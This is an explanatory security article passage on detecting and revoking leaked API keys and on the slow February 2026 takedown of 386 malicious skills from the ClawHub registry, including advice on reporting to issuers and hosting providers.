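Scanning for leaked keys works best when the keys are easy to recognise. Cloudflare (2026) now begins its account tokens with "cfat_" and ends them with a checksum, a short value calculated from the other characters, so a scanner can reject a random string that happens to start with "cfat_". Cloudflare's own scanner uses the format to log or block traffic that contains a token, but it can't detect tokens created before the change.

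Leaked keys often remain active long after they are found. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, and about 64% of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked four years later. Some issuers may be reluctant to revoke keys automatically because doing so sometimes interrupts a customer's business, but leaving a stolen key with broad access active is more harmful than the interruption.

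Even immediate revocation may come too late against a thief who tests keys in seconds. Push protection, which refuses an upload that contains a key, prevents the exposure. Neither measure helps with keys that an infostealer sends privately to its operator, because those keys never appear where a scanner can find them. Someone who discovers another person's key should send it privately to the issuer rather than post it and hope a scanner reacts.

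### Takedowns on ClawHub in February 2026

Paul McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times about the 386 malicious skills he had traced during ClawHavoc. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he was told Steinberger had too much else to do. When McCarty updated his findings on 3 February, most of the skills were still available in ClawHub's public GitHub repository, and the attackers' server still seemed to be running.

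O'Reilly, who had earlier demonstrated the fake download counts, had volunteered as the project's security representative by 4 February and promised an announcement within days. ClawHub began scanning with VirusTotal that month. This was fairly quick for a volunteer project that had become famous a week earlier, but anyone who installed one of the skills before then was unprotected.

Removing skills didn't stop attackers from reusing the method. Unit 42 found two near-copies in May. A registry that blocks only the hashes of removed files will miss such copies. A registry also has to remove the files from every public repository it controls, or people can keep installing them from there.

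Someone who reports malicious skills to a registry and gets no response can also write to the company hosting the attackers' server or download page. McCarty found that all 386 skills on his list relied on one server, so shutting it down would have disrupted all of them, including those still in the repository, at least until the attackers published new versions that used a different server.
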